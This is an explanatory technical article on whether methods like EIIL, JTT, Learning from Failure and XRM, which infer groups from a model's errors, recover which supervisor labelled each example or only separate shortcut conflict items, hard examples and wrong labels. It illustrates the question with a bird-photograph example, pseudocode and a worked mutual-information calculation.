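# Inferring which supervisor labelled what when identities are missing: do the recovered groups reflect supervisors or example difficulty?

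## Labels from several supervisors with no record of who gave which

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples paired with labels, which may come from a specialist, a paid worker, a written rule or another model. Large datasets usually combine several such sources, and the combined file often holds one label per example with no record of where it came from. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed methods that divide such a file into groups based on where a trained model's predictions differ from the labels. The groups they find may not correspond to the sources.

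Suppose a conservation group wants to label 10,000 bird photographs as waterbird or landbird. An ornithologist labels 2,000 of them slowly, looking at bills and feet. A worker on piece rates labels 5,000 at a few seconds each and sometimes presses the wrong key. A small image classifier labels the last 3,000, and it relies heavily on the background because its training photographs mostly showed waterbirds on water. Someone then joins the three batches, shuffles the rows and saves only the images and labels. Another team later trains on the file and notices what looks like a duck on grass, labelled "landbird". The classifier may have gone by the grass, the worker may have slipped, or the ornithologist may have had a reason to decide the bird was not a duck, but the file doesn't contain enough information to tell which.

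### How the identities go missing

A programme at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, came close to this example. Futurism described internal documents, obtained by the magazine Inc, about the company's "Bulba Experts" work for Google's AI systems. The programme was meant to use authorities in the relevant fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors submitted large amounts of gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-written reasoning, described in the documents as spam. Many of them were still paid. Any of this material that reached a training set would have been described as expert work.

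Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several of OpenAI's contractors had lost their jobs after being caught having AI do their work. Others may have gone undetected. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from online workers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed answers from a large language model (LLM). Most of the 44 discarded or flagged such answers, and only 13.6%, about six people, kept them without any special treatment. But the share who had noticed LLM answers rose with experience, to 60% among those with more than five years, so some of those who had noticed none had probably missed them.

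A click on one of two buttons, unlike free text, leaves no traces of style, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. They also describe a common way of cheating, in which a worker answers some questions honestly and copies an LLM's answers to the rest. Recording workers' names would not separate the worker's answers from the LLM's, because both would appear under the same name. Open use of AI also makes human and LLM labels harder to tell apart. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who saw an LLM's suggested labels adopted them so readily that the distribution of labels moved towards the model's own.

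Much of the loss occurs because dataset makers collect several opinions on each item and publish only the winning label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) examined 135 hate-speech datasets and found that most merge the opinions into one label, 48 of them by simple majority. Nine discard the items on which people disagreed. Medical imaging datasets are often merged the same way. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, object that an image which six of ten experts called positive then looks identical to one on which all ten agreed. A label decided by vote comes from a group whose members may change from item to item. Outsiders can rarely recover the individual votes. Those behind the two driving-image datasets in *Minority Reports* (2025) are not public, and *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators,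 lists the scarcity of unmerged data as a limitation.

Privacy is the remaining reason, and probably the weakest. Lionetti and colleagues grant that releasing raw annotations can sometimes raise privacy, ethical or legal problems. But a learner doesn't need names. In *Modeling Multiple Annotator Expertise in the Semi-Supervised Learning Scenario*, Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2012) needed only an anonymous key showing which labels came from the same person.

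### The problem in symbols

Each example has an input x (the photograph) and a truth t (waterbird or landbird). The file pairs x with a recorded label y, which may differ from t. The supervisor s is whatever produced y, human or not. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) counts pretrained models and fixed decision rules among annotators. A shortcut z is a feature that usually agrees with the truth without determining it, here the background. An example is a conflict item when z and t point to different labels, as with a duck on grass. Routing is the rule that assigns examples to supervisors. It can be random or depend on type or difficulty, as when a team sends only the difficult photographs to the ornithologist.

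Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, studied nearly this situation. Their training set consists of subsets, each from a different labeller, with one label per example. They assume that examples are assigned to labellers at random, so every subset has the same mix of inputs, and that the learner knows who labelled each subset. Their method trains a separate model to imitate each labeller, then uses every model to label the whole dataset, which supplies the repeated labels that the data lack. Since the 1970s, statisticians have been able to estimate each person's accuracy from repeated labels when identities are known. Without a record of who labelled which subset, the method cannot train the separate models.

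What remains, however large the file grows, is the frequency of each label for each kind of input. If routing depends only on the input, that frequency is a blend:

p(y | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) Σₜ p(t | x) p(y | x, t, s)

The probability of finding label y on input x is an average over the supervisors who might have received x and the truths x might have. The learner observes the left-hand side of the equation and tries to infer the terms on the right.

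The last factor contains x as well as s, which is a problem because a supervisor's error rate then depends partly on which examples that supervisor received. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise*, observed that radiologists label blurry images less well than sharp ones, and that blur affects some labellers more than others. Blur may also cause a trained model to make errors. An example's difficulty is how likely a model of a given kind is to get it wrong even when its recorded label is correct.

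### Training on the average, and training across environments

Ordinary training makes no use of s or z. It chooses the model parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over the n examples, where the loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the recorded label:

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). A model trained this way can do well on average but badly on a small group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of photographed birds placed on land or water backgrounds, mostly the matching ones. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained by ERM classified 97.3% of test images correctly overall, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations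 of bird and background, was only 60.0%.

Two well-known alternatives require a division of the training data into environments. An environment is a subset treated as one source, and the learner looks for relations that stay stable from one to the next. Write Rₑ(θ) for the average loss within environment e. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss of whichever environment currently fares worst:

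minimize over θ: maxₑ Rₑ(θ)

Sagawa and colleagues used one group for each combination of label and background. With default settings, worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9% on Waterbirds but stayed at 41.1% on a dataset of celebrity faces. A large network can fit every training image. The training loss is then close to zero in all groups, so taking the maximum no longer picks out a worst group. With a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents a perfect fit, Group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 21.3% for ERM under the same penalty.

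Invariant risk minimization (IRM) puts its condition on the relation between features and labels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain it with cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. Suppose also that cows and camels are equally common and that camels keep to sand just as often as cows keep to grass. A green background then means "cow" with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, while the shape of the animal means the same thing in both. IRM looks for a representation Φ, a function that turns the input into features, for which the expected label does not depend on the environment:

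E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂] for every feature value h and every pair of environments

A representation that discards everything also passes this test, so IRM asks for low loss at the same time. Formally, it minimizes the summed loss Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and a classifier w on top of it, subject to w being the best possible classifier for Φ in each environment separately. That problem is hard to solve directly, and Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

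minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ produces the prediction itself and w is a dummy multiplier. If moving w away from 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the predictor is not optimal there, and the penalty, weighted by λ, grows.

In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) acknowledge that IRM's guarantees hold only under restrictive assumptions, such as a linear data-generating process and many environments. They also cite a comparison in which neither IRM nor related methods consistently beat ERM.

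Both learners need e, but people commonly discard it when they prepare datasets. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. Shuffling also removed the information about what stays stable across writers. Researchers have since tried to reconstruct the missing e. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) reviews one such method, ZIN, which learns a mapping that assigns weights to different environments.

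Supervisors fit the IRM condition badly when treated as environments. Suppose the ornithologist mislabels 2% of waterbirds and the hurried worker mislabels 10%. With waterbirds coded as 1, the expected recorded label for a true waterbird is 0.98 in one environment and 0.90 in the other. The condition compares recorded labels, so even a representation that captures the truth perfectly violates it. A division that exposes a shortcut can therefore differ from a division by supervisor, and a method that finds one may not find the other.

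### When the student copies its supervisor

The problem has drawn attention in AI safety because of weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used this as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The researchers trained a small model on true labels, had it label fresh examples, and trained a large model on the result. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on true labels. One risk is that the student learns to predict what its supervisor would say, including its errors, because those errors fall on particular kinds of input and a capable student can learn the pattern. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and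 Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), advises against training the student for too long, since it then overfits to the weak labels. Burns and colleagues call their setting a debiasing problem with an unknown bias, and they list retraining on high-loss examples among the existing tools for such problems.

### Four causes of an apparent error

Methods for this kind of retraining include EIIL, proposed by Creager and colleagues, and the related JTT. Both start with a reference model, usually one trained in the ordinary way, and divide the data using its errors or confidence. An error here can only mean a mismatch with y, since the file does not contain t.

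Suppose the reference model predicts "landbird" for a photograph labelled "waterbird". The label may come from a supervisor with a different rule. For example, the ornithologist may count every gull as a waterbird, while the worker and the classifier call gulls in ploughed fields landbirds. The label may also be correct. The photograph could show a duck on grass, where the model has followed the shortcut, or a distant shape in fog that most models of this kind would misclassify whatever the background. Or the worker may have pressed the wrong key when labelling a sparrow.

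These cases need different treatment. The duck should get more weight in training, because the model can learn from it that a bird on grass isn't always a landbird. Giving the sparrow more weight would train the model on a wrong label. Extra weight on the foggy photograph may help, or the photograph may be too hard for the model. For the gull, somebody has to decide whose rule the model should follow. The causes also overlap. A hurried worker makes more mistakes on foggy photographs, and if the team sends all of those to the ornithologist, a group of hard examples is also a group of one supervisor's labels. Some wrong labels produce no error. If the classifier labelled a duck on grass a landbird and the reference model predicts the same, the prediction matches the label.

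An inferred partition is how such a method divides the data without access to recorded groups. Which of the four causes does it reflect?

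## How the methods divide a dataset

EIIL, JTT and related methods use the inputs x, the recorded labels y and a model trained on them, but not the supervisor s. If someone changed which supervisor produced each label in the bird file without changing any photograph or label, the methods would return the same groups. A group can match a supervisor only when that supervisor's labels lead to a recognizable pattern of errors in the model.

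Two photographs from the bird file illustrate the procedures. One shows the duck on grass, a conflict item correctly labelled "waterbird". The other shows the sparrow that the hurried worker labelled "waterbird" by mistake. Suppose the sparrow is on grass too. The photographs then have the same kind of background and the same recorded label, but they show different birds and so have different correct labels.

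### EIIL: looking for the least stable division

IRM starts with known environments and looks for a model whose features relate to the labels in the same way in each of them. In environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), Creager and colleagues reverse the search by holding a model fixed and looking for the environments across which that relation changes most.

The fixed model is the reference model Φ. Each example i then receives a soft assignment qᵢ(e), the probability that it belongs to environment e. Creager and colleagues use two environments, so one number per example is enough: qᵢ(1) = qᵢ and qᵢ(2) = 1 − qᵢ. The loss in an environment becomes a weighted sum over the whole dataset:

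R̃ₑ(Φ, q) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) ℓ(Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Ordinary IRM adjusts the model to make the gradient penalty small. EIIL leaves the model alone and adjusts q to make the penalty large:

maximize over q: Σₑ ‖∇_w R̃ₑ(w·Φ, q)‖, with the gradient taken at w = 1

In outline:

```
f ← train on (x, y) by ERM, then freeze
q_i ← random number between 0 and 1, for every example i
repeat for a fixed number of steps:
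    for e = 1, 2:
        R_e(w) ← (1/N) · Σ_i q_i(e) · loss(w · f(x_i), y_i)
    change q so that |dR_1/dw| + |dR_2/dw| at w = 1 increases
put example i in environment 1 with probability q_i, otherwise in 2
train a new model on the two environments with IRM or Group DRO
```

Creager and colleagues also tried updating the model and the assignments in alternation, but this brought no benefit.

When there are two classes and the model produces a single score, a short calculation gives the best q. Code "waterbird" as 1 and "landbird" as 0. Let uᵢ be the reference model's score for example i, meaning its log-odds for "waterbird", and let pᵢ be the matching probability. With the usual log loss, example i contributes

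gᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) uᵢ

to the gradient. When the model predicts the recorded label, gᵢ is negative, because a larger multiplier w would make a correct prediction more confident and so reduce the loss. When the model predicts the other label, gᵢ is positive. The objective adds up the contributions within each environment and then takes the absolute value, so positive and negative contributions in the same environment cancel. The total is largest when one environment holds all the positive contributions and the other holds all the negative ones. In this simple case, then, the best division is between the reference model's errors and its correct predictions.

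Suppose the reference model has learned only the background and gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.1 for any bird on land, which corresponds to a score of about −2.2. The duck and the mislabelled sparrow each contribute (0.1 − 1) × (−2.2), or about +1.98. A correctly labelled sparrow on grass contributes about −0.22. EIIL therefore puts the duck and the mislabelled sparrow in the same environment, and the correctly labelled sparrow in a different one.

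Suppose the model has also learned a little about birds. It gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.3 for the duck and 0.03 for the sparrow. The duck's contribution falls to about +0.59, while the sparrow's rises to about +3.37. With more training, the model might give the duck a probability of 0.6, which would make its contribution negative and move it to the ordinary examples. The sparrow stays in the error group until the model memorizes its label. Improving the reference model can therefore remove conflict items from the error group while leaving the wrong labels in it.

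Creager and colleagues found that environment inference on Waterbirds worked better when the reference model was trained for one pass through the data than when it was trained for longer. They suspect that ERM relies on easy features such as the background early in training. A model that fits every training label leaves no errors for the objective to separate.

### What Proposition 1 guarantees

The main theoretical result in the EIIL paper concerns a reference model that uses only the shortcut. Suppose the input combines a shortcut z with valuable features v, and that z and the label y each take two values. Proposition 1 has two parts:

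1. If the environments differ in how often y agrees with z, then a model that uses only z violates the invariance condition as much as possible.
2. If the model uses only z, then one division that violates the condition as much as possible puts the examples with y = z in one environment and those with y ≠ z in the other.

The second part follows from how Creager and colleagues measure the violation. They use the difference between the two environments in the expected label, given the model's output. Photographs with a land background (z = 0) all have the label 0 in the environment where y = z and the label 1 in the environment where y ≠ z, so the expected labels differ by 1. For water backgrounds the labels are 1 and 0, so the difference is also 1. Two averages of zeros and ones cannot differ by more than 1, so no other division produces a larger violation.

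By the same measure, ordinary environments can be weak. In the coloured version of MNIST that Arjovsky and colleagues built to test IRM, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. For a classifier that uses only colour, the expected labels differ by 0.1 between those environments, compared with 1 when the examples are divided by whether colour agrees with the label. Creager and colleagues conclude that a learner may do better with inferred environments than with those supplied.

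The y in the proposition is the recorded label. With two classes, y differs from z when the label is correct and the shortcut is wrong, as with the duck, or when the label is wrong and the shortcut is correct, as with the mislabelled sparrow. If both are wrong, they agree, so a duck on grass labelled "landbird" goes into the y = z environment. Even with an ideal reference model, the division isolates neither the conflict items nor the wrong labels.

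The guarantee also depends on the reference model using only z. If it uses a mixture of z and v, Creager and colleagues say EIIL may still find useful environments, but the proposition no longer guarantees that those environments violate the condition as much as possible.

### The binned version and the split by errors

Splitting the data by label, ignoring z, reaches the same maximum as splitting it by agreement with the shortcut. If every "waterbird" label were in one environment and every "landbird" label in the other, the expected labels for each background would again be 1 and 0.

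A simplified version of EIIL makes these ties easier to see. It sorts the examples into bins according to the reference model's output, so that all the examples in a bin have nearly the same prediction. With the labels coded as +1 and −1, it then chooses q to maximize

Σ_b ( Σᵢ in b yᵢ qᵢ(1) − Σᵢ in b yᵢ qᵢ(2) )²

Within a bin, the value is largest when all the +1 labels are in one environment and all the −1 labels are in the other. The square removes the sign, so either environment can receive the +1 labels, and the choice can differ from bin to bin. With B occupied bins, 2^(B−1) different divisions score equally well.

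A very confident reference model's predictions fall into only two bins, one near "waterbird" and one near "landbird". In the "waterbird" bin, the model is correct on examples labelled "waterbird" and wrong on those labelled "landbird". In the "landbird" bin, the reverse is true. This leaves only two ways to divide the dataset. One is a split by error, which puts the correct predictions from both bins in one group and the errors in the other. The other is a split by class, which puts all the examples labelled "waterbird" in one group and all those labelled "landbird" in the other.

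The binned objective scores them equally, and Creager and colleagues note that several optima exist. The gradient objective does distinguish between them, at least in the two-class case worked out above, because it adds up the contributions from both bins before taking the absolute value. In a split by class, the errors and correct predictions would partly cancel.

When Creager and colleagues applied the binned version to a large dataset of online comments, it consistently separated the reference model's errors from its correct predictions. They replaced it with a simpler, direct split by error, which they noted is the same as the first stage of JTT. The reference model they selected by tuning on this dataset gave the same answer for every comment, so its errors were all the comments of one class, and the inferred environments were just the class labels.

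Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, try to prevent that outcome and to depend less on a strongly biased reference model. Their network has a shared body and several output heads, one per environment. Each example goes to the head that best predicts its recorded label, and training then makes the heads more different. An extra penalty discourages any division in which knowing the environment reveals the label. This rules out a pure split by class, but it would not separate the duck from the sparrow. If one head has learned to predict "landbird" from land and another to predict "waterbird" from land, both photographs go to the second head because both are labelled "waterbird".

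### JTT: repeating the errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, skip the search over environments. They train a reference model by ERM for T steps, collect the training examples whose recorded labels it fails to predict, and train a new model on a dataset that repeats those examples:

```
f ← train on (x, y) by ERM for T steps
errors ← all i for which f(x_i) ≠ y_i
D ← examples in errors, λ_up times each; all other examples once
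train a new model on D by ERM
```

The second model therefore minimizes

λ_up · Σᵢ in error set ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σᵢ not in error set ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

With λ_up = 1, this is ordinary training. If λ_up is 20 and the error set holds 5% of the examples, those examples make up just over half of the second model's training data.

Liu and colleagues stop training the first model early, because a model that fit every label would leave the error set empty. They build on the observation that a network of limited complexity tends to fit groups where an easy shortcut works, such as landbirds on land, before groups where it fails. They hope that the first model's errors come from the groups where the shortcut fails.

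A reference model that has learned only the background predicts "landbird" for both example photographs, so both enter the error set. With λ_up = 20, the second model trains on 20 copies of the correctly labelled duck and 20 copies of the mislabelled sparrow. It either learns from the sparrow copies that sparrows are waterbirds or, if the network is large enough, memorizes that photograph. JTT has no later step that could treat the two photographs differently.

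The choice of T affects which of them enter the error set. After very few steps the reference model may have learned almost nothing, so the error set is close to arbitrary. With longer training, the model may learn to recognize the duck before it memorizes the sparrow's label, and then only the sparrow stays in the set. Liu and colleagues choose T and λ_up by training the second model under different settings and measuring its worst-group accuracy on a smaller validation set with group labels. Because these groups depend on the shortcut, the validation set adds some information about z, but none about s. If its labels are reliable, it may also show when repeating wrong labels has harmed the second model, and lead to a smaller λ_up, but it would not show which examples caused the harm.

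When EIIL splits the dataset by error, it thus starts with the same two groups as JTT. EIIL then passes them to an invariant learner or to Group DRO, which adjusts each group's weight during training, whereas JTT sets the weights once and trains as usual.

### Learning from Failure: both models at once

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), a predecessor of JTT, trains two networks side by side, updating both on each batch of data. The first network, B, is deliberately biased. The weight of each example in training the second network, D, depends on how much difficulty B has with it.

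One experiment tested when a network picks up a shortcut, using coloured digits in which colour and digit were strongly correlated. A network trained to recognize the digit relied on the colour, but a network trained to recognize the colour did not rely on the digit. A correlation did harm only when the shortcut was easier to learn than the intended feature. In those cases, the loss on ordinary examples soon fell to almost zero, while the loss on conflict items rose before it fell. Stopping a reference model early therefore reveals whichever feature is easiest to learn, but someone still has to assume that this feature is the shortcut.

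To strengthen the effect, Nam and colleagues train B with a generalized cross-entropy loss. If p is the probability that B gives to the recorded label, and k is a setting between 0 and 1, the loss is

(1 − pᵏ) / k

Its gradient equals that of the ordinary log loss multiplied by pᵏ. With k = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps about 93% of its usual influence, while one with p = 0.05 keeps about 12%. B therefore learns mainly from examples it already predicts well. The second network D uses the ordinary log loss, with each example weighted by

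W = loss of B / (loss of B + loss of D)

The weight is close to 1 when B does much worse than D on an example, and close to 0 when B does much better.

This relative weight treats the duck and the sparrow slightly differently. Suppose B gives the label "waterbird" a probability of 0.05 on both, and D has learned enough about birds to give it 0.5 on the duck but only 0.05 on the sparrow. The duck's weight is about 0.81 and the sparrow's is 0.5. But D's larger error on the sparrow makes up for the smaller weight, so the two photographs have similar effects on D's training. If D later memorizes the sparrow's label and gives it a probability of 0.9, the sparrow's weight rises to about 0.97, although by then little error remains to correct.

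The loss that Nam and colleagues use to find conflict items came from research on wrong labels. According to *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022), it was designed to fit the easy, clean examples first and memorize the hard, noisy ones slowly. In that earlier use, an example with a low p was probably mislabelled, so it was given less influence. In Learning from Failure, B also gives such an example less influence, but D gives it more. Nam and colleagues compare their results with earlier findings that networks learn randomly labelled examples late. The duck and the sparrow are therefore both learned late.

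### XRM: two networks and changing labels

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that it is difficult to stop training the first model at the right moment without group labels. JTT and EIIL need precise control over how much that model learns, and researchers usually get it from a validation set with human-labelled groups. Pezeshki and colleagues object that this requires the information the method is supposed to discover. XRM (cross-risk minimization) is meant to work without group labels.

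XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. For every training example, one network has trained on it and the other has not. An error by the network that has not seen the example cannot be hidden by memorization. On its own, however, this would not be enough. Pezeshki and colleagues expected that two ordinary networks would still classify about half of the minority examples correctly, which would spread those examples over both environments. They therefore change the labels during training to make the networks rely more on the shortcut:

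```
put each training example in half A or half B at random
repeat until the networks settle:
    update network a on half A and network b on half B,
        using the current labels
    for every training example i:
        c, p ← most likely class and its probability,
               from the network that does not train on i
        with probability (p − 1/C) · C / (C − 1):
            current label of i ← c
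e_i ← 1 if a or b fails to predict the original label y_i,
      otherwise 0
```

C is the number of classes, and the loss gives each class equal weight. For two classes, the probability of a change is 2p − 1. This is zero when the network is undecided, as both networks are at the start of training, and 0.9 when the network is 95% confident. If the predicted class is already the current label, the label stays the same. A label can change back if the other network's prediction changes later.

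The last step of the outline, the cross-mistake rule, assigns an example to the second environment if either network disagrees with the example's original label. Because the rule needs only the two finished networks, it also works for validation examples, which neither network has trained on. The short program printed in the XRM paper overwrites the training labels as it runs, so anyone who copies it needs to save the original labels first for this comparison. Pezeshki and colleagues then form one group for each combination of label and environment, giving four groups in the bird dataset, and pass these to Group DRO or a similar learner.

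Suppose the duck and the mislabelled sparrow are both in half A. Network b, which has not trained on either, relies on the background and predicts "landbird" for both with 95% confidence. At each round, each label has a 90% chance of changing to "landbird", so both soon change. This corrects the sparrow's label but makes the duck's wrong, and the duck becomes one more example that trains network a to associate grass with "landbird". At the end, both networks predict "landbird" while both original labels are "waterbird", so the cross-mistake rule puts both photographs in the second environment, in the same group.

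XRM has thus corrected the sparrow's label along the way, but it does not keep the correction. Group DRO trains on the original label and gives the sparrow's group more weight if the group does badly. Another method, CrossSplit, also trains two networks on separate halves of the data but uses their mistakes in the opposite way. Pezeshki and colleagues explain that CrossSplit treats a confident error on an unseen example as a sign that the label is wrong, and adjusts the label so that the network doesn't memorize it. Used on the bird file, CrossSplit would probably correct the sparrow's label but corrupt the duck's. The networks' predictions do not show which method to use, so the choice depends on which kind of example someone expects to find.

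XRM's rule for choosing settings such as the learning rate has the same ambiguity. Pezeshki and colleagues run the procedure with several settings and keep the one with the largest share of changed labels at the last step, because they take each changed label as evidence that the networks rely on a shortcut. They discard the rare runs in which every example of one class is misclassified. If many of the original labels are wrong, however, the share may also be high because of those errors, including ones that a network using only the bird would change.

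Pezeshki and colleagues describe their groups as dividing examples by "hardness", which may or may not match environments people have marked. They do not say that the groups recover where the data came from. They aim for a division that helps the next learner, and a useful division can mix examples from several sources.

### Other signals in newer work

More recent methods change how the division is found or used, but they do not add information about supervisors. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) addresses a circular problem in which identifying a shortcut requires suitable environments, but defining those environments requires knowing which correlation is the shortcut. It therefore lets the definition of the environments be adjusted during training.

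*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) builds the partition into the network. Its method, NCT, sends examples to different parts of a model according to whether the model classifies them correctly. The paper describes its contribution as making the partition a lasting part of the architecture, not as finding the groups more accurately. Correctness again means agreement with the recorded label, so if a model had relied on the background, the duck and the mislabelled sparrow would count as the same kind of error. The paper also reviews ExMap, which clusters heatmaps showing which parts of an image a trained model bases its decisions on. ExMap could therefore separate examples that a split by error would put together. But two photographs would still have similar heatmaps if the model used only the grass in both.

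Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses a signal that appears only after training has finished. By then the network has fitted the conflict items too, and its loss no longer distinguishes them from ordinary examples. Kumar applies a fixed perturbation to the inputs and checks which predictions change. The idea is that the network classifies ordinary examples by a shared rule, such as "grass means landbird", but fits each conflict item through details specific to that input. These fits are more fragile, so the predictions for conflict items change far more often. The method needs two passes through the trained network for each example, and it doesn't use early stopping or group labels at any stage.

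This works as intended for the duck. The network has fitted "waterbird" to a photograph that its main rule would label "landbird", and a small disturbance is likely to undo the fit. But the sparrow's wrong label also doesn't follow a shared rule. A network that has memorized that label has probably used details of that one photograph, so by Kumar's explanation its prediction should be just as fragile, or more fragile if the network has also learned what sparrows look like.

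## A worked example with two supervisors

We can count what these groups contain in a small invented example. Two supervisors, A and B, label 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of land birds. The background matches the bird in 800 photographs, 400 of each kind, and the other 200 are conflict items such as the duck on grass. A labels 700 photographs, always correctly, and B labels 300, always according to the background. The photographs are assigned at random, so both supervisors receive the same mix.

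| | Labels from A | Labels from B |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird | 560, all correct | 240, all correct |
| Conflict item | 140, all correct | 60, all wrong |

With the supervisors' names removed, the file has wrong labels on 30% of its conflict items and no other items. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, call this pattern subgroup-concentrated label noise. They create it by corrupting labels in a dataset's rare groups, whereas here it comes from a supervisor who follows a consistent rule.

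### Two reference models, two error sets

Suppose the reference model has learned only the background. Its predictions agree with all of B's labels, and with A's labels wherever the background matches the bird. Its error set is therefore A's 140 labels on conflict items, which are 14% of the data and all correct.

Now suppose the reference model has learned to recognize the birds. This bird model's predictions match every label from A and differ only from B's 60 labels on conflict items. Its error set is 6% of the data, and every label in it is wrong.

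Each error set contains only one supervisor's labels, but only 20% of them: 140 of A's 700 labels, or 60 of B's 300. On the 800 photographs where the background matches the bird, A and B would give the same label, so no model's errors can separate their labels.

The recorded label agrees with the bird in 940 photographs and with the background in 860, so a network that trains for long enough should learn the bird. One that stops early may have learned only the background, if that is easier. *NeuronTune* (2025) proves that when a shortcut holds for more than three quarters of examples and is much less noisy than the real feature, most of a model's errors occur on examples where the shortcut fails. The 80% in this example meets the first condition, but the proof applies only if the background is also much less noisy than the bird.

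Creager and colleagues produced both situations with coloured digits by changing how many labels they flipped at random. Colour agreed with the recorded label 85% of the time on average. When they flipped more than 20% of the labels, colour predicted the label better than shape did, and the reference model learned colour. EIIL then did at least as well as IRM did when given the supplied environments. When they flipped fewer than 10%, the reference model learned shape and EIIL failed. When the reference model was instead hand-coded to use only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

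### Measuring the match with supervisors

Precision is the share of a group's labels that came from a given supervisor, and recall is the share of that supervisor's labels that the group contains. Liu and colleagues used both measures to compare JTT's error sets with the group on which ordinary training does worst. When we apply them to supervisors, both error sets above have 100% precision and 20% recall.

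Mutual information combines the two into one number. It measures how much knowing an example's group g reduces uncertainty about its supervisor s:

I(s; g) = Σ p(s, g) log₂ [ p(s, g) / (p(s) p(g)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of supervisor and group, and the result is in bits. It is zero when the groups have the same mix of supervisors. The most it can be is the uncertainty about the supervisor before anyone looks at the groups:

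H(s) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

All 140 labels in the background model's error set are A's, so there is no uncertainty about who gave them. The other 860 labels include 560 from A and 300 from B, which leaves 0.93 bits of uncertainty per label. The average over the whole file is 0.86 × 0.93 ≈ 0.80 bits, compared with 0.88 before the split, so the split provides about 0.08 bits of information per label. The same calculation for the bird model gives 0.11 bits.

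A perfect method could not do much better. Someone who knew the true bird, the background and the recorded label for every photograph could name the supervisor on the 200 conflict items, but would learn nothing about who labelled the other 800. The maximum is therefore 0.2 × 0.88 ≈ 0.18 bits. A method needs three groups to reach it: A's conflict items, B's conflict items and everything else. With two groups, the maximum is the bird model's 0.11 bits.

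Pure groups can also be useless for guessing who labelled what. Without any groups, the best guess is "A" every time, which is right for 700 photographs. After the background model's split, "A" is still the better guess in both groups, so guessing is still right for only 700. The bird model's split raises this to 760.

High recall can be just as misleading. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a dataset at the median of a score for how strongly the model supports each recorded label. If we apply that rule to the background model and break ties at random, the low-scoring half contains A's 140 conflict items and 360 other photographs, about 234 of them A's. Recall for A rises from 20% to 53%, but precision falls to 75%, barely above A's 70% share of the file, and the mutual information is only 0.008 bits.

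*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses mutual information differently, to check whether constructed environments can be predicted from the input features. If they can't, the paper argues, its penalty on differences between environments has nothing to penalize. When photographs are assigned to supervisors at random, a photograph gives no information about its supervisor, so the true division by supervisor would fail this check.

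### What extra weight does to the wrong labels

JTT repeats the error set λ_up times, but in this example the repeats matter only on conflict items, where A gave 140 correct labels and B gave 60 wrong ones.

With the background model as reference, JTT repeats A's labels. At λ_up = 6, A's labels count as 840 and B's as 60, which raises the correct share of the weight on conflict items from 70% to 93%. An ideal learner would have followed the majority anyway, but a network that tends to learn the easier background now incurs a much higher training loss for relying on it.

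With the bird model as reference, JTT repeats B's labels. They outweigh A's once

60 λ_up > 140, or λ_up > 2.33

At λ_up = 6, wrong labels have 72% of the weight on conflict items, and at λ_up = 100 they have 98%. The second model then learns to follow the background even though the first had already learned to recognise the birds, so a better reference model leads to a worse final model.

The threshold is the ratio of the two workloads, 0.7 to 0.3, so it would be the same if the background matched the bird 95% of the time. It is also lower than the factors Liu and colleagues chose for JTT, which were 100 for Waterbirds, 50 for the celebrity faces, and 6 for each of two text datasets. Tuning on reliable validation labels should rule out a large factor here, but someone who copied a published value would skip that check.

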